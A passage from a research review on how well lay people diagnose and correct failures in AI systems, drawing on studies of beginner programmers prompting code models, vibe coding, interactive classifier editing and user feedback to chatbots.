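To find out whether wrong ideas cause wrong diagnoses, researchers would have to change people's ideas while keeping the evidence the same. They could randomly assign lay people to a short lesson on how chatbots work or an equally long one on an irrelevant topic, such as the history of computing. A quiz would check that the first lesson had worked. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) included such a quiz, which asked whether language models generate text by predicting words, copying, using search engines or following strict rules. Everyone would then diagnose the same failures, whose causes the researchers had already confirmed with the causal test.

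As in the proposed comparison of lay people with experts, the study should include equal numbers of each kind of failure, here invented answers and answers based on old documents. It should score the two kinds separately, because people who had merely learned to say "it made that up" would do well on the invented answers. Participants should also be able to ask for one more piece of evidence, such as the list of documents the chatbot retrieved, because beliefs may matter mainly by affecting where people look.

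If false beliefs are the main obstacle, the lesson should improve diagnoses of both kinds of failure, and help most among people who began with the database theory. If it improves diagnoses of invented answers but makes people worse at spotting old documents, it has only taught them a different default answer. If quiz scores rise but diagnoses improve only once people see the retrieved documents, missing evidence causes most of the difficulty.

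## Do people find the fault when their own instructions fail?

The request is the only part of an AI system that the user can fully see and change, and it is the easiest part to put through the causal test. Research on failed instructions can therefore compare what people blame with what is actually at fault more closely than research on hidden documents or faulty servers can. The best evidence comes from beginners who asked a language model to write short programs, because software can check whether a program gives the right answers.

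### What beginning programmers blamed

Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, recruited 120 students at three selective American institutions who had taken only an introductory programming course. Each student worked on eight problems from a set of 48, similar to those in their course. For each problem, they saw a few inputs with the correct outputs, then wrote a prompt (the text a user gives a model) describing the program in English. Codex, an OpenAI model released in 2021, wrote the code. The interface presented it as a cartoon character called Charlie the Coding Cow.

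The software ran the code and highlighted any failed tests, so the students didn't have to notice failures. They could edit the prompt and try again, but they couldn't edit the code. On average, students eventually solved 57% of their problems, though only 24% of their attempts worked. One student succeeded on the 32nd attempt, and another gave up after 26.

In interviews afterwards, 91 of the 120 students described some difficulty getting Charlie to understand them. Of these, 23 thought they had written a good description and Charlie had failed to understand it. When the researchers asked how Charlie worked, 46 students said it relied on keywords, and 16 of them thought it used the keywords to look up code in a dictionary or database. Students with this theory stressed the importance of programming terms. One had forgotten to mention that the program should return a result. When the student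 added this, a return statement appeared in the code, and the student concluded that Charlie was looking for words that matched programming functions.

That edit introduced a technical word, but it also gave the model new information. The student credited the word, but could not have told from the screen whether the word or the information made the difference.

Only four students said that forgetting terminology had made prompts hard to write. When asked what they did after a failure, 48 said they added detail and 21 said they added coding language. Students also misjudged which problems gave them trouble. They most often named problems with nested structures, such as lists inside lists, as the hardest, but they solved 68% of those and only 33% of the sorting problems.

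### Changing the words and nothing else

Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, tested the vocabulary diagnosis on 1,749 prompts that 80 students had written in this experiment. They examined whether prompts failed because the students supplied all the necessary information but used words the model couldn't interpret, or because they left out information the model needed.

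To test the effect of wording, the researchers chose 12 programming concepts, such as a list, a string (a piece of text) and returning a result. They took each student's first and last prompts for each problem, 953 in all, and marked every reference to these concepts. They then replaced all the references to one concept with another term students commonly used, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. For example, "convert the input into integers" became "convert the input into whole numbers". They ran 65 of these substitutions, some making the prompts more technical and others less.

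Two versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, then wrote programs from the original and altered prompts. The researchers estimated each success rate from 200 sampled programs and compared the rates before and after each substitution. This comparison applies the causal test to a single word or phrase.

Most of the effects were small, and correcting non-standard terms did not reliably improve results. If poor vocabulary had been the main cause of the failures, these corrections should have made many of the weak prompts work.

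Success rates fell when "set" replaced the word for a list, and when "print" or "display" replaced "return". These substitutions changed what the prompt asked for, so they are closer to false information than to poor style. A set is a different kind of data from a list, and printing a result shows it on the screen without handing it back to the program.

An earlier analysis of the same prompts found that those with certain technical terms succeeded more often. Lucchetti and colleagues think this is because prompts with non-standard terms tended to have other weaknesses too, which correcting the terms did not fix. Teachers and researchers had also named vocabulary as a barrier, so the experts who relied on watching students made much the same mistake as the students.

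### The missing detail

Lucchetti and colleagues studied missing information by dividing each problem into "clues", pieces of information about what the program should do. Most problems had three to six clues. Experienced programming teachers then reviewed 303 sequences of attempts, each by one student on one problem, and recorded which clues the first prompt contained and how each later edit changed them.

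Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained every clue and 40% of the time when they lacked at least one. Some of the prompts that succeeded despite missing clues stated the answers to the tests, so they would fail on any other input. In others, the function's name supplied the missing information.

One problem asked for a program to add up a grocery bill. A student's first prompt told the model to multiply the quantity of each item by its price, add the results, and multiply the total by one plus the tax rate. The resulting code failed some of the tests, even though the prompt seems complete.

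| Shopping | Tax | Result of the student's instructions | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 eggs at $0.99, 1 milk at $1.49, 2 loaves at $3.50 | 7% | 14.43 × 1.07 = 15.4401 | 15.44 |
| The same | 0% | 14.43 × 1.00 = 14.43 | 14.43 |
| 2 loaves at $3.50 | 50% | 7.00 × 1.50 = 10.50 | 10.50 |

The first result was too high by a hundredth of a cent. The student saw from the failed tests that the program had to round its answer, so they added a sentence telling the model to "shorten it to two decimal places" if it had more. The next program passed every test.

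The student reached this correct diagnosis without knowing how language models work or using the technical term "round". The student also changed nothing else in the prompt, much as the causal test requires. With only one run before the change and one after, chance could explain the success, but the arithmetic makes this unlikely. Most students who tried the problem found the same solution in two attempts.

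Another student's first prompt included most of the clues but also left out the instruction to round. The student's first edit was trivial, and the second added detail about the structure of the grocery list, which the prompt already described well. The third supplied a different missing clue, and the student then gave up. Many others had reached the same point and succeeded by adding the rounding instruction. Adding detail was the right general strategy, and 48 of the interviewed students said they used it, but it helps only if the person adds the missing detail.

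Rewording an existing clue sometimes worked. Of the edits that led directly to a working program, 43% added no new clue, though most of these elaborated on an existing one. When a prompt contained fewer than half of the clues, changing how detailed those clues were led to success only 11% of the time.

### Going in circles

Students often edited a prompt and got a program that failed in exactly the same way as an earlier one, which Lucchetti and colleagues call a cycle. Students who got into a cycle eventually solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for those who didn't. For longer cycles, the rate fell to 14%.

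In 90% of the cycles, the prompt lacked at least one clue. Yet 75% of the edits within cycles only rewrote what the prompt already contained, and more than half of those rewrites left the amount of detail unchanged. Of the 44 attempts that escaped a cycle, 13 did so when the student added a new clue, 20 when the student added detail to an existing one, and only seven through a trivial edit.

These figures don't prove that cycles cause failure. Harder problems produced both longer cycles and many more failures, and a student who succeeds quickly has no time to enter a cycle. The content of the edits is more informative, because students who lacked a piece of information mostly kept changing something else.

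The feedback students received was also confusing. Nguyen and colleagues counted 104 times when a student changed the prompt and Codex returned the same code, and 72 of the 120 students experienced this at least once. Students gave up on a problem 340 times, 70 of them after this happened. Getting identical code after an edit is useful evidence that the edit didn't address the problem, but students mostly described it as frustrating. Others resubmitted an unchanged prompt and got a different program. One student asked, "if I'm not changing anything, why is that changing?" A student who doesn't expect random variation can easily credit an irrelevant edit for a lucky result.

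Some of the failures came from the software around the model. In 88 cases, Codex wrote a complete function and then started more code that it didn't finish, so the program couldn't run. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to a setting that let the model write too much. Students couldn't see or change the setting, and describing the problem better wouldn't have fixed it. When the code contained this or another syntax error, students gave up 22% of the time.

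### How much this settles

The evidence against the vocabulary diagnosis is stronger than the evidence for missing information, because wording was the only thing Lucchetti and colleagues changed experimentally. They observed which clues the prompts contained but didn't add the missing clues to failed prompts and rerun them. Students who remember every clue may also write more clearly, which could explain part of the gap between 86% and 40%. The researchers could test this by making two copies of each failed prompt, adding one missing clue to the first and an irrelevant sentence of the same length to the second, and sampling 200 programs from each.

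The clues are also partly circular. The researchers compiled them from what successful prompts tended to contain and from prompts written by experts, so it isn't surprising that prompts with all the clues tended to succeed. They did examine the exceptions and found no student who seemed to be working from a different set of clues.

The students had used Codex, but the researchers tested the substitutions on Llama 3.1, a newer model. Odd vocabulary that had caused errors in Codex might not cause them in Llama. The wording experiment therefore shows that better terms wouldn't have helped much with Llama, but it doesn't rule out that they would have helped some students using Codex.

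The substitutions covered only technical terms, but a prompt can be badly worded in other ways. One student had to write a program that added up the masses of the planets in a collection of data. The prompt contained every clue, but the data was named "planets". The model confused the name with the ordinary meaning of the word, so the program counted everything in the collection. The student would have been right to blame the wording, and a different phrase might have fixed the problem.

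No one compared each student's explanation in the interview with the faults in that student's own prompts. An explanation like "Charlie doesn't understand me" is too vague to count as right or wrong, because it could refer to a bad choice of words or a missing detail. Vocabulary was mostly the wrong thing to blame, but we can't say how many of the 120 students blamed it wrongly.

### Judging a chatbot from one conversation

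People who write instructions for a chatbot usually have no pass-or-fail tests like those used for programs, so they must decide for themselves how many conversations to try. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched people without expertise in AI try to improve a chatbot that guided users through a recipe. The chatbot used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and the researchers gave participants a tool for testing their instructions systematically.

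Participants rarely tested their instructions systematically, and tried ideas as they occurred to them. After one success, they tended to assume that the instruction would keep working, and after one failure, that the chatbot couldn't do what they wanted.

Suppose an instruction works in 70% of conversations. Someone who tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing it succeed and concluding that the problem is solved. The chance of three successes in a row is 0.7³, or about 34%, and the chance of ten is about 3%, so a few more conversations would usually reveal the fault. They would also make people less likely to reject a good instruction because of one failure, since an instruction that works 90% of the time has a one in ten chance of failing on the first try.

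The participants also treated the chatbot much as they would treat a person, which reflects the tendency to expect machines to think as people do. They relied on their experience of instructing other people, and preferred to tell the chatbot what to do rather than show it examples of good replies, although examples often worked better with models of that time.

The same habit may explain why students omit details. Someone who asks a friend to work out a grocery bill doesn't need to mention rounding, because the friend knows that nobody can pay a hundredth of a cent. People constantly leave such things unsaid in conversation, which usually saves effort. With a model, they have to guess which details it will fill in correctly, and talking to people gives them little practice at that.

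### A larger class and a newer model

Models have become much better at filling in details since Codex. Pădurean, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches*, studied more than 900 engineering students in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland in 2024. The students had to work out from a picture what a program should do and describe it to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. If the code was wrong, they could continue the conversation.

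Of the 920 students who tried the three easier problems, 887 solved all three. Many said the model inferred details they hadn't mentioned. Among students whose first prompt failed, at least 98% eventually solved each of the easier problems, compared with 75%, 60% and 44% for the three harder ones. Some students stopped after solving one harder problem because that was enough for their marks, which partly explains the lower figures.

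Pădurean and colleagues examined about half of the students' failed first prompts and listed what was missing. Depending on the problem, between 63% and 94% didn't specify the type of value the program should return, such as a whole number. Between 34% and 93% didn't adequately explain what the program should do. The researchers suggest that students either failed to see that these details mattered or relied too heavily on the model to infer them.

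This resembles the finding about missing clues, but the evidence is weaker. The researchers examined only failed prompts, so we don't know whether successful ones left out the same things just as often. Some omissions were probably harmless. For example, the researchers counted it as a mistake if a student didn't use the picture's names for the program's inputs, even though the software that checked the code didn't require those names. The number of omissions also had little or no relationship with the number of messages a student sent (correlations between −0.02 and 0.19). A student who omitted five things might have needed to supply only one of them.

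For the harder problems, the researchers analysed 174 students' accounts of what they did when the code was wrong. Most commonly, students clarified their request or looked at the picture again. Fewer said they examined the failed tests or traced through the code to find the error. Failed tests are often the most direct evidence of what is missing, as with the grocery bill, but students who reported using them didn't solve significantly more of the problems than those who didn't.

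One student used the tests without diagnosing the faults, by copying each failed test into the chat with its expected and actual results. The model could then mostly correct the code itself. Another student resubmitted the same prompt several times and compared the programs, reasoning that the differences would reveal which parts of the description the model was misinterpreting. This is a sensible experiment, because if the programs differ only in how they handle an empty list, the prompt probably doesn't specify what to do with one.

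### Building software without reading the code

More recent tools can build a whole application from a conversation. In February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for making software this way while paying little or no attention to the code. Karpathy described pasting in error messages without comment and, if that failed, sometimes asking for random changes until the bug went away. People who work like this aren't trying to diagnose the fault. Karpathy can read the code when this fails, but someone with no programming training may have no alternative.

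In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025) gave 19 students an hour to build a budgeting application with Replit, a service designed for vibe coding. Nine were taking an introductory programming course and ten an advanced software engineering course. Of the students' 377 prompts, 61% were attempts to fix something that had gone wrong. The students tested the application constantly, but only 2% of their interactions with it involved unusual inputs such as negative numbers or empty fields. They rarely looked at the code.

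The advanced students described faults more specifically than the beginners. On average, beginners complained of a fault but gave almost no useful information about it, as in "it's still not working", in 28.9% of their prompts. Advanced students did so in 8.4% of theirs. Seven of the ten advanced students referred to particular pieces of code or error logs in their prompts, compared with one of the nine beginners. Four students abandoned their work and started again, three of them mainly to give the AI simpler or smaller tasks. Starting again can remove a fault, but it changes too much at once to show what the fault was.

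Codex received only the function's name and inputs and the student's latest description, so a vague complaint would have been useless to it. Newer tools can read and edit the existing code, so "it's still not working" may sometimes be enough. Geng and colleagues recorded what the students wrote, but not how often each kind of prompt fixed the fault. The difference between the groups therefore shows that beginners gave the AI less information, but doesn't show how much this reduced their chances of fixing the fault.

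A survey suggests that the pattern extends beyond students. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) covered 162 people who used vibe coding, divided equally among people with no programming background, novices and professional developers. All three groups were similarly aware that the code might be fragile or look correct while hiding problems. But non-developers agreed more than professionals that they responded to errors by writing another prompt instead of debugging the code. They were also more likely than either of the other groups to say they sometimes gave up because they couldn't understand the code. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who said they never did were non-developers.

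These differences were fairly small. Group membership explained about 5% of the variation in answers about re-prompting and 7% in answers about giving up. After the researchers controlled for how long people had used vibe coding and how much they programmed without it, group membership no longer predicted re-prompting. People with more experience of either kind re-prompted less. This suggests that practice matters more than professional status, though people who are good at debugging may also choose to program more. The answers were also self-reported, and about a quarter of the participants the researchers could check had described their programming experience differently four weeks earlier.

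Writing another prompt isn't necessarily a sign of misdiagnosis. For people who can't read code, it may be the best repair available, particularly if they describe exactly what they did and what happened. Even students who have begun to learn programming find generated code hard to read. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 beginners' understanding of program descriptions with their understanding of code written by a model, and concluded that reading the code was a serious barrier. Someone who can't read the code can still discover that an application loses track of expenses entered in December, and may be able to get it fixed without locating the fault in the program.

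Experienced programmers have more options. *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) analysed more than eight hours of video in which programmers talked through their work as they built software by prompting an AI. The programmers scanned the generated code quickly, tested the application, and debugged both with the AI's help and by hand. They used their expertise to decide when to stop prompting and edit the code themselves. The sample was only five videos and included nobody without programming experience, so the study can't show how much worse a lay person would have done on the same projects.

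Some of this skill may be teachable. In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, Tran (2026) tested a 45-minute lesson with guided practice that requires no background in computer science. The lesson probably made people modestly better at telling a model what they wanted a program to do, and Tran suggests that prompting may take more time and practice to learn. A general lesson can teach people to compare the result they expected with the one they got, but they still have to work out which detail is missing from each new request.

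## Do corrections based on lay diagnoses repair the system?

The students who described programs to a model needed only one program to work, and automatic tests showed them when it did. But a correction to a system that many people use also affects cases the person making it never sees, so it can fix the failure they saw and still leave the system no better overall, or make it worse.

### Four outcomes

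A correction is a change that someone makes to a system, or to its instructions, because of a diagnosis. It can have four outcomes, and several can occur together:

- Repair: the correction removes the failures the person saw and others with the same cause, without creating new ones.
- Symptom fix: the failures the person saw disappear, but their cause remains and keeps producing others.
- Regression: cases that used to come out right now go wrong.
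- Entrenchment: the person becomes more confident in a wrong diagnosis because the correction seemed to work. This is a change in the person, so the system's error rate can't reveal it.

Suppose the shop with the refund chatbot keeps a list of 1,000 customer questions with known answers. The chatbot gets 100 of them wrong, all because of an outdated page about returns. The manager has seen ten of these failures, and in each the chatbot accepted a sale item that the shop doesn't take back. The manager decides that the chatbot is too eager to please, and adds a hidden instruction to refuse all refunds on sale items. This corrects the ten answers and five similar ones. But the shop does take back faulty sale items, which the chatbot now refuses, so 30 answers that were right become wrong.

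| Test cases | Wrong before | Wrong with the new instruction | Wrong if the shop replaces the page instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 failures the manager saw | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 unseen failures with the same cause | 90 | 85 | 3 |
| 900 cases that used to be right | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 115 | 3 |

A manager who rechecks only the ten complaints finds all ten fixed, although total errors have risen from 100 to 115. The instruction is both a symptom fix and a regression, whereas replacing the page would have been a repair. If the manager is now surer that the chatbot is too eager to please, the instruction has also caused entrenchment.

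A tester may not know which unseen failures share a cause. One solution is to set aside a random half of the known failures before anyone attempts a correction, and to look at them only afterwards. If people then adjust the correction to suit those cases, the cases no longer count as unseen. The check for regressions also has to be fairly large. A manager who tested only 20 of the 900 previously correct answers would miss all 30 new errors about half the time.

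### How a useless correction seems to work

Even a careful person can become convinced of a wrong diagnosis. Suppose a request to a chatbot succeeds 60% of the time, however the user words it. After a failure, a user who keeps editing the request until it works has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) of success within three edits, and will probably credit the last one. Because people usually edit a request only after it fails, a later success looks like an improvement even when the edit had no effect.

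One success is some evidence that an edit helped, but not much. Suppose the user thinks it equally likely that the edit does nothing and that it raises the success rate to 80%. After one success, the probability that it helped should be

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57

so the user should be only slightly more confident than before. To tell a 60% success rate from an 80% one reliably, the user would need about

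(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

runs of each version, or roughly 80. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 set the risk of a false alarm at 5% and the chance of detecting a real improvement at 80%. Few customers would send the same request 160 times.

Constant failures are much easier to learn from. If the original request succeeded only 5% of the time, a single success after the edit should raise the user's confidence from 50% to 94%. The student who told the model to round a grocery bill was in roughly this position, because the model would have gotten the same arithmetic wrong every time. Entrenchment is therefore mainly a danger with failures that come and go, as many chatbot failures do.

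How often people are misled in this way is less clear, because experiments on corrections seldom ask how sure people are of a diagnosis before and after acting on it. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect evidence. Its 18 participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, judged whether a classifier had correctly named the bird in a photograph. Some could first tell the classifier which parts of the photograph to use and see whether its answer changed. When the classifier's original answer was wrong and it gave the same answer again, these participants judged it correctly only 53% of the time, compared with 65% when their guidance led the classifier to the right answer. A wrong answer may have seemed more convincing when the classifier repeated it after being guided. But the photographs on which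 it repeated its mistakes may also have been the hardest ones, which people would have found difficult anyway. Overall, participants who could guide the classifier were right 73.6% of the time, which was not significantly different from 72.7% for those who couldn't.

### Editing a classifier word by word

*Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) measured whether people's edits improved a classifier on cases they hadn't seen. The classifier used about 6,460 words and short phrases to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. It was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees.

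The 25 people who edited the classifier had taken a machine learning course or built models themselves, so they were practitioners rather than lay people. Each participant saw 56 words, one at a time, with examples of their use and the classifier's scores with and without the word. They then judged whether the word was relevant to whether a review was positive. If they chose "not relevant", the software removed the word and retrained the classifier.

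The scores were F1 scores, which combine two quantities. Precision is the share of the reviews the classifier calls positive that really are positive, and recall is the share of the positive reviews that it finds. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and a perfect classifier scores 1.

For each participant, the software trained the classifier on 400 reviews and calculated the displayed scores from another 100. Wu and colleagues then tested the edited classifier on 2,500 reviews not used in the editing.

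| Reviews used for scoring | Average F1 before editing | Average F1 after editing |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 behind the displayed scores | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| 2,500 unseen reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

Participants saw the classifier's score rise by 0.04 on 100 reviews, but on unseen reviews it became slightly worse, by an amount that chance could explain. The gain means that the classifier got only a few more of the 100 reviews right, and over 56 decisions some edits will suit those particular reviews by luck. A few participants ended up with a better classifier, but its score had gone up and down along the way, and the researchers found nothing that distinguished these participants from the rest.

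Participants relied mostly on their own sense of the words. On average they removed 28 of the 56 words, and the displayed scores favoured removing about 14 of those 28. If participants had ignored the scores, about 13 of their removals would have matched the scores by chance.

The experiment with lay people had no real classifier. In it, 100 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, made the same kind of decision with scores the researchers had invented, so their choices couldn't improve or damage anything. But the researchers could compare how the two groups decided. Leaving out a smaller term for the interaction between the two factors, they modelled the log-odds that a person would keep a word as

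log-odds = a + b·ΔS + c·|P|

where ΔS is the difference the word made to the displayed score and |P| is the strength of its emotional tone, which is high for "awful" and low for "thing". For the crowdworkers, b was 1.06 and c was 3.46. For the practitioners, they were 1.10 and 3.27. Both groups therefore gave tone about three times as much weight as the scores. This suggests that lay people's edits would have done about as little good as the practitioners' did, but the researchers didn't measure that.

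Wu and colleagues simulated 97,200 editing sessions to check that the result didn't depend on one classifier. The sessions covered film reviews, tweets and emails, three types of classifier, and several ways of choosing edits. Overall, the edits had no reliable effect. They helped slightly when the software had 500 examples to work with and did slight harm when it had 5,000. One type of simulated user deliberately attempted a symptom fix, picking a misclassified document and changing the classifier until it classified that document correctly. This strategy was not reliably worse than the others, although the researchers had expected it to be the worst.

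This experiment is stronger evidence about corrections than about diagnoses. Nobody asked participants what had caused an error, and the classifier had no planted fault, so removing the right word might not have repaired anything. It does show that people can see a score improve after their edits even though the system is no better.

### Describing what the failures have in common

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result from asking people to describe a pattern of errors. The 26 participants were native English speakers with some programming experience, and they did not need to know anything about machine learning. They worked with two image classifiers, one that sorted birds into waterbirds and landbirds and one that labeled celebrities as blond or not.

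Both classifiers had learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Most waterbirds in the training photographs had water behind them, so the bird classifier often misclassified waterbirds pictured in front of a forest. In the celebrity photographs, hair colour was correlated with gender, and the other classifier tended to miss blond men.

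Participants saw photographs from one category, such as waterbirds, with the classifier's correct answers on the left and its mistakes on the right. They completed the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it". CLIP, a model that measures how well text matches an image, then found the photographs that fitted the description, and the interface scored the description. Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each classifier.

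The score measures how well a description separates the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers. Suppose the classifier recognised 100 waterbirds and missed 20, and CLIP finds a forest in 16 of the 20 mistakes and 10 of the 100 correct answers. The description "forest" then correctly identifies 80% of the mistakes and correctly excludes 90% of the other photographs. The average is 85%, and

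error score = 2 × (0.85 − 0.5) = 0.7

A description that perfectly separates the photographs of mistakes from those of correct answers scores 1. "Bird" would score about 0 because it fits both equally well. CLIP produces a degree of similarity instead of a yes or no, so the software tries different cut-offs and uses the one that gives the highest score.

A high score shows that a feature accompanies the errors, but retraining comes closer to testing whether it causes them. The software splits the training photographs in that category into those that fit the description and those that don't, then retrains the classifier's last layer to reduce whichever group's average error is larger. A classifier that relies on water to recognise waterbirds will do badly on the forest group, so this training pushes it towards features that work for both groups.

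Lee and colleagues looked mainly at worst-group accuracy. For the bird images, this is the lowest accuracy among four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land.

| Classifier and measure | Ordinary training | Participants' average | Best participant | One of the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, worst group | 63.4% | 69.8% | 82.5% | 75.7% |
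| Birds, overall | 96.0% | 84.1% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| Blond hair, worst group | 31.1% | 83.7% | 88.8% | 89.1% |
| Blond hair, overall | 95.4% | 93.2% | 92.9% | 92.1% |

Lee and colleagues report an average gain of 17.1% for the worst-served groups, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with ordinary training, participants' descriptions raised worst-group accuracy by about 6 percentage points on the bird task and 53 on the blond-hair task. Most of the 53 points didn't require a description, since giving blond and non-blond photographs equal weight in training had already raised worst-group accuracy to 65.8%.

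Good descriptions named something common in the mistakes and rare in the correct answers, such as "forest" for the birds or "men" for the celebrities. Bad ones were often too general. Some participants just repeated the category ("birds" or "hair"), and others wrote something like "the model is wrong". Some found only visually obvious errors, such as those involving a large object. But participants who saw a low score could try again, and a few noticed that the classifier often missed people with dirty blond or bleached hair, which the researchers hadn't expected.

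The averages in the table are somewhat inflated because they use only each participant's best description, which the researchers identified after retraining. In real use, people would have only the error score to guide them. The score often favoured "men", but only four of the 26 descriptions that produced the best blond-hair classifiers mentioned men. Others included "buns", "glasses", "smiles" and "pink". Some of these may work indirectly. "Women", for example, divides the photographs in almost the same way as "men", and the retraining doesn't depend on which group is which. But participants' results for this classifier varied little, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, so the retraining method may account for much of the improvement. Retraining with irrelevant descriptions would show how much, but Lee and colleagues' comparisons don't include such a control.

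The researchers also used Clarify on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They described 31 kinds of photograph that a classifier often got wrong, such as sliding doors on cars, which it missed because most sliding doors in its training photographs were in buildings. Retraining raised average accuracy on these 31 kinds from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which shows that such a correction can cause very little regression. The researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, with the help of software that picked out promising categories and suggested keywords, so the result isn't evidence about lay diagnosis.

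### Why the two results differ

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. Wu and colleagues scored the classifier on all the unseen reviews together, whereas Lee and colleagues emphasised the worst-served group. Judged only by overall accuracy, the bird classifier would have seemed badly damaged, since its error rate rose from 4% to about 16%. The correction partly repaired the classifier but also caused a large regression. Whether that is worthwhile depends on where people use the classifier. If nearly every waterbird it classifies is on water, the correction does more harm than good, but if backgrounds vary, relying on water would cause frequent errors.

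Another difference is that the bird classifier made many mistakes for a single reason that participants could see and name. The review classifier had no known fault of this kind, so there may have been none for participants to find.

A description can also add information that the training data lacks. The labels show which birds are waterbirds, but not that the background is irrelevant. Participants in the other experiment could only remove words, often ones that were relevant to the classification.

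An older experiment suggests that people without training can supply useful information about words too. In *End-User Feature Labeling*, Das, Moore and colleagues (2013) studied a method in which people tell a classifier which words or phrases indicate each category. They recruited 43 people with no background in machine learning and excluded computer science students. Each participant saw 24 messages from online newsgroups, already sorted into four topics (computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space), and had twelve minutes to highlight anything that would help the software sort future messages. Participants highlighted about 32 words or phrases on average.

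These labels improved accuracy on new messages for all the methods that learned only from sorted messages and labels. About 40% of the labels were for features the software hadn't been using, such as "cold" combined with "flu", and including them improved the results slightly.

The participants' labels were less useful than ideal labels, which a program chose using the right answers for the whole collection. Participants picked words closely related to a topic, but those aren't always the best predictors. For example, nobody highlighted "writes", the most informative word for the medicine topic.

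Poorer labels also harmed some methods more than others. Compared with a standard classifier that used no such labels, one method that also learned from unsorted messages did much better with ideal labels but worse with participants' labels. Another method of this kind improved with both sets of labels. The same lay advice can therefore repair or damage a system, depending on how the software uses it. Software that treats advice as a hint can ignore a bad suggestion when the data contradict it. Wu and colleagues' software removed every word it was told to remove, and they suggest treating such input more sceptically in future.

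The classifiers in the newsgroup experiment also had much more room to improve, since they started with only 24 messages, while the review classifier had 400 reviews. This fits the simulations, in which edits helped slightly with little data and did harm with more. The amount of data doesn't explain all the results, though, because Clarify improved classifiers that had plenty of it. The system's explanations to users may also matter. Wu and colleagues note that scores generally rose as people gave more feedback to EluciDebug, a message sorter built by Kulesza and others that explained its predictions.

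### Correcting systems built on language models

People can now correct some systems by describing what they want in ordinary language. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) compared this with older methods. Thirty-seven people with no programming experience built filters to remove unwanted YouTube comments about gun control. They spent 15 minutes with each of three tools: one for marking examples, one for writing keyword rules, and one for describing unwanted comments to GPT-4. Each person had first chosen which of 100 comments they wanted to remove, to provide a standard for judging the filters.

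The GPT-4 filters had the highest F1 scores. On average, they reached 95% of their peak within five minutes and improved very little after that. Participants kept adding new categories of unwanted comments, which raised recall, but they seldom made existing categories more specific, and precision stayed level or fell. If 60% of the comments a filter removes are unwanted, then doubling the number it removes from 20 to 40 also doubles the number of innocent comments it removes, from 8 to 16. A person who checks only whether the filter now catches a particular insult won't notice that it has also started removing more innocent comments, which is a regression.

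The tool showed which of a participant's descriptions had removed a comment, so participants could often locate the fault, but they couldn't always fix it. One participant's filter removed "Jessica is the best", apparently because of a description about harmful language, and the participant couldn't work out why. Participants often focused on a few misclassified comments and reworded their descriptions until GPT-4 got those right. This method makes it easy to correct individual errors without fixing their cause, although the study didn't count how often that happened.

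People may be better at adding what is missing than at correcting what is wrong. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 users taught a system an activity by demonstrating and narrating it, then corrected what it had learned. Most had time for only one round of corrections. On average, the system's programs became 16.7% more complete, but the 6.9% gain in correctness could have been due to chance. Even so, 18 of the 20 users said correcting the system was easy. With so few users, the difference between the two gains may also be due to chance, but the comment filters showed a similar pattern.

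Corrections can also interfere with one another. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) examines conversations in which a user repeatedly asks a model to change a program. The model may drop a requirement from an earlier message, or the accumulated changes may break something that used to work. Two possible remedies are to restate the earlier requirements with each new request, and to go back to the last working version and try again. Neither requires programming experience, but the user would first have to notice the regression.

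A lay complaint can help repair a single answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise answers that users had objected to in 1,000 real conversations, with and without seeing the objection. Seeing it raised the share of answers that Gemini 3 Flash fixed from 70% to 89%, and the share that Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed from 26% to 53%. Another model judged whether each revision addressed the objection, so giving in to a mistaken user could count as a fix. On these conversations, that model also agreed only weakly with a human checker (an agreement of 0.24).

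In a cleaner test, the researchers had a model plant errors in good answers and write the feedback itself, so the feedback described a real error. Gemini fixed 95.6% of the errors with the feedback and 86.3% without it, while Qwen fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without it. The judge agreed well with human checkers in this test (0.81). The results show that accurate feedback helps, but the test didn't measure how often users' own feedback is accurate.

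A company that wants to learn from complaints also has to recognise which corrections worked. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the real conversations in which only the revision made with the user's objection had solved the problem, and asked the judging model which revision was better overall. It chose the successful one only 34% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. A company that relied on such a judge could discard many useful corrections.

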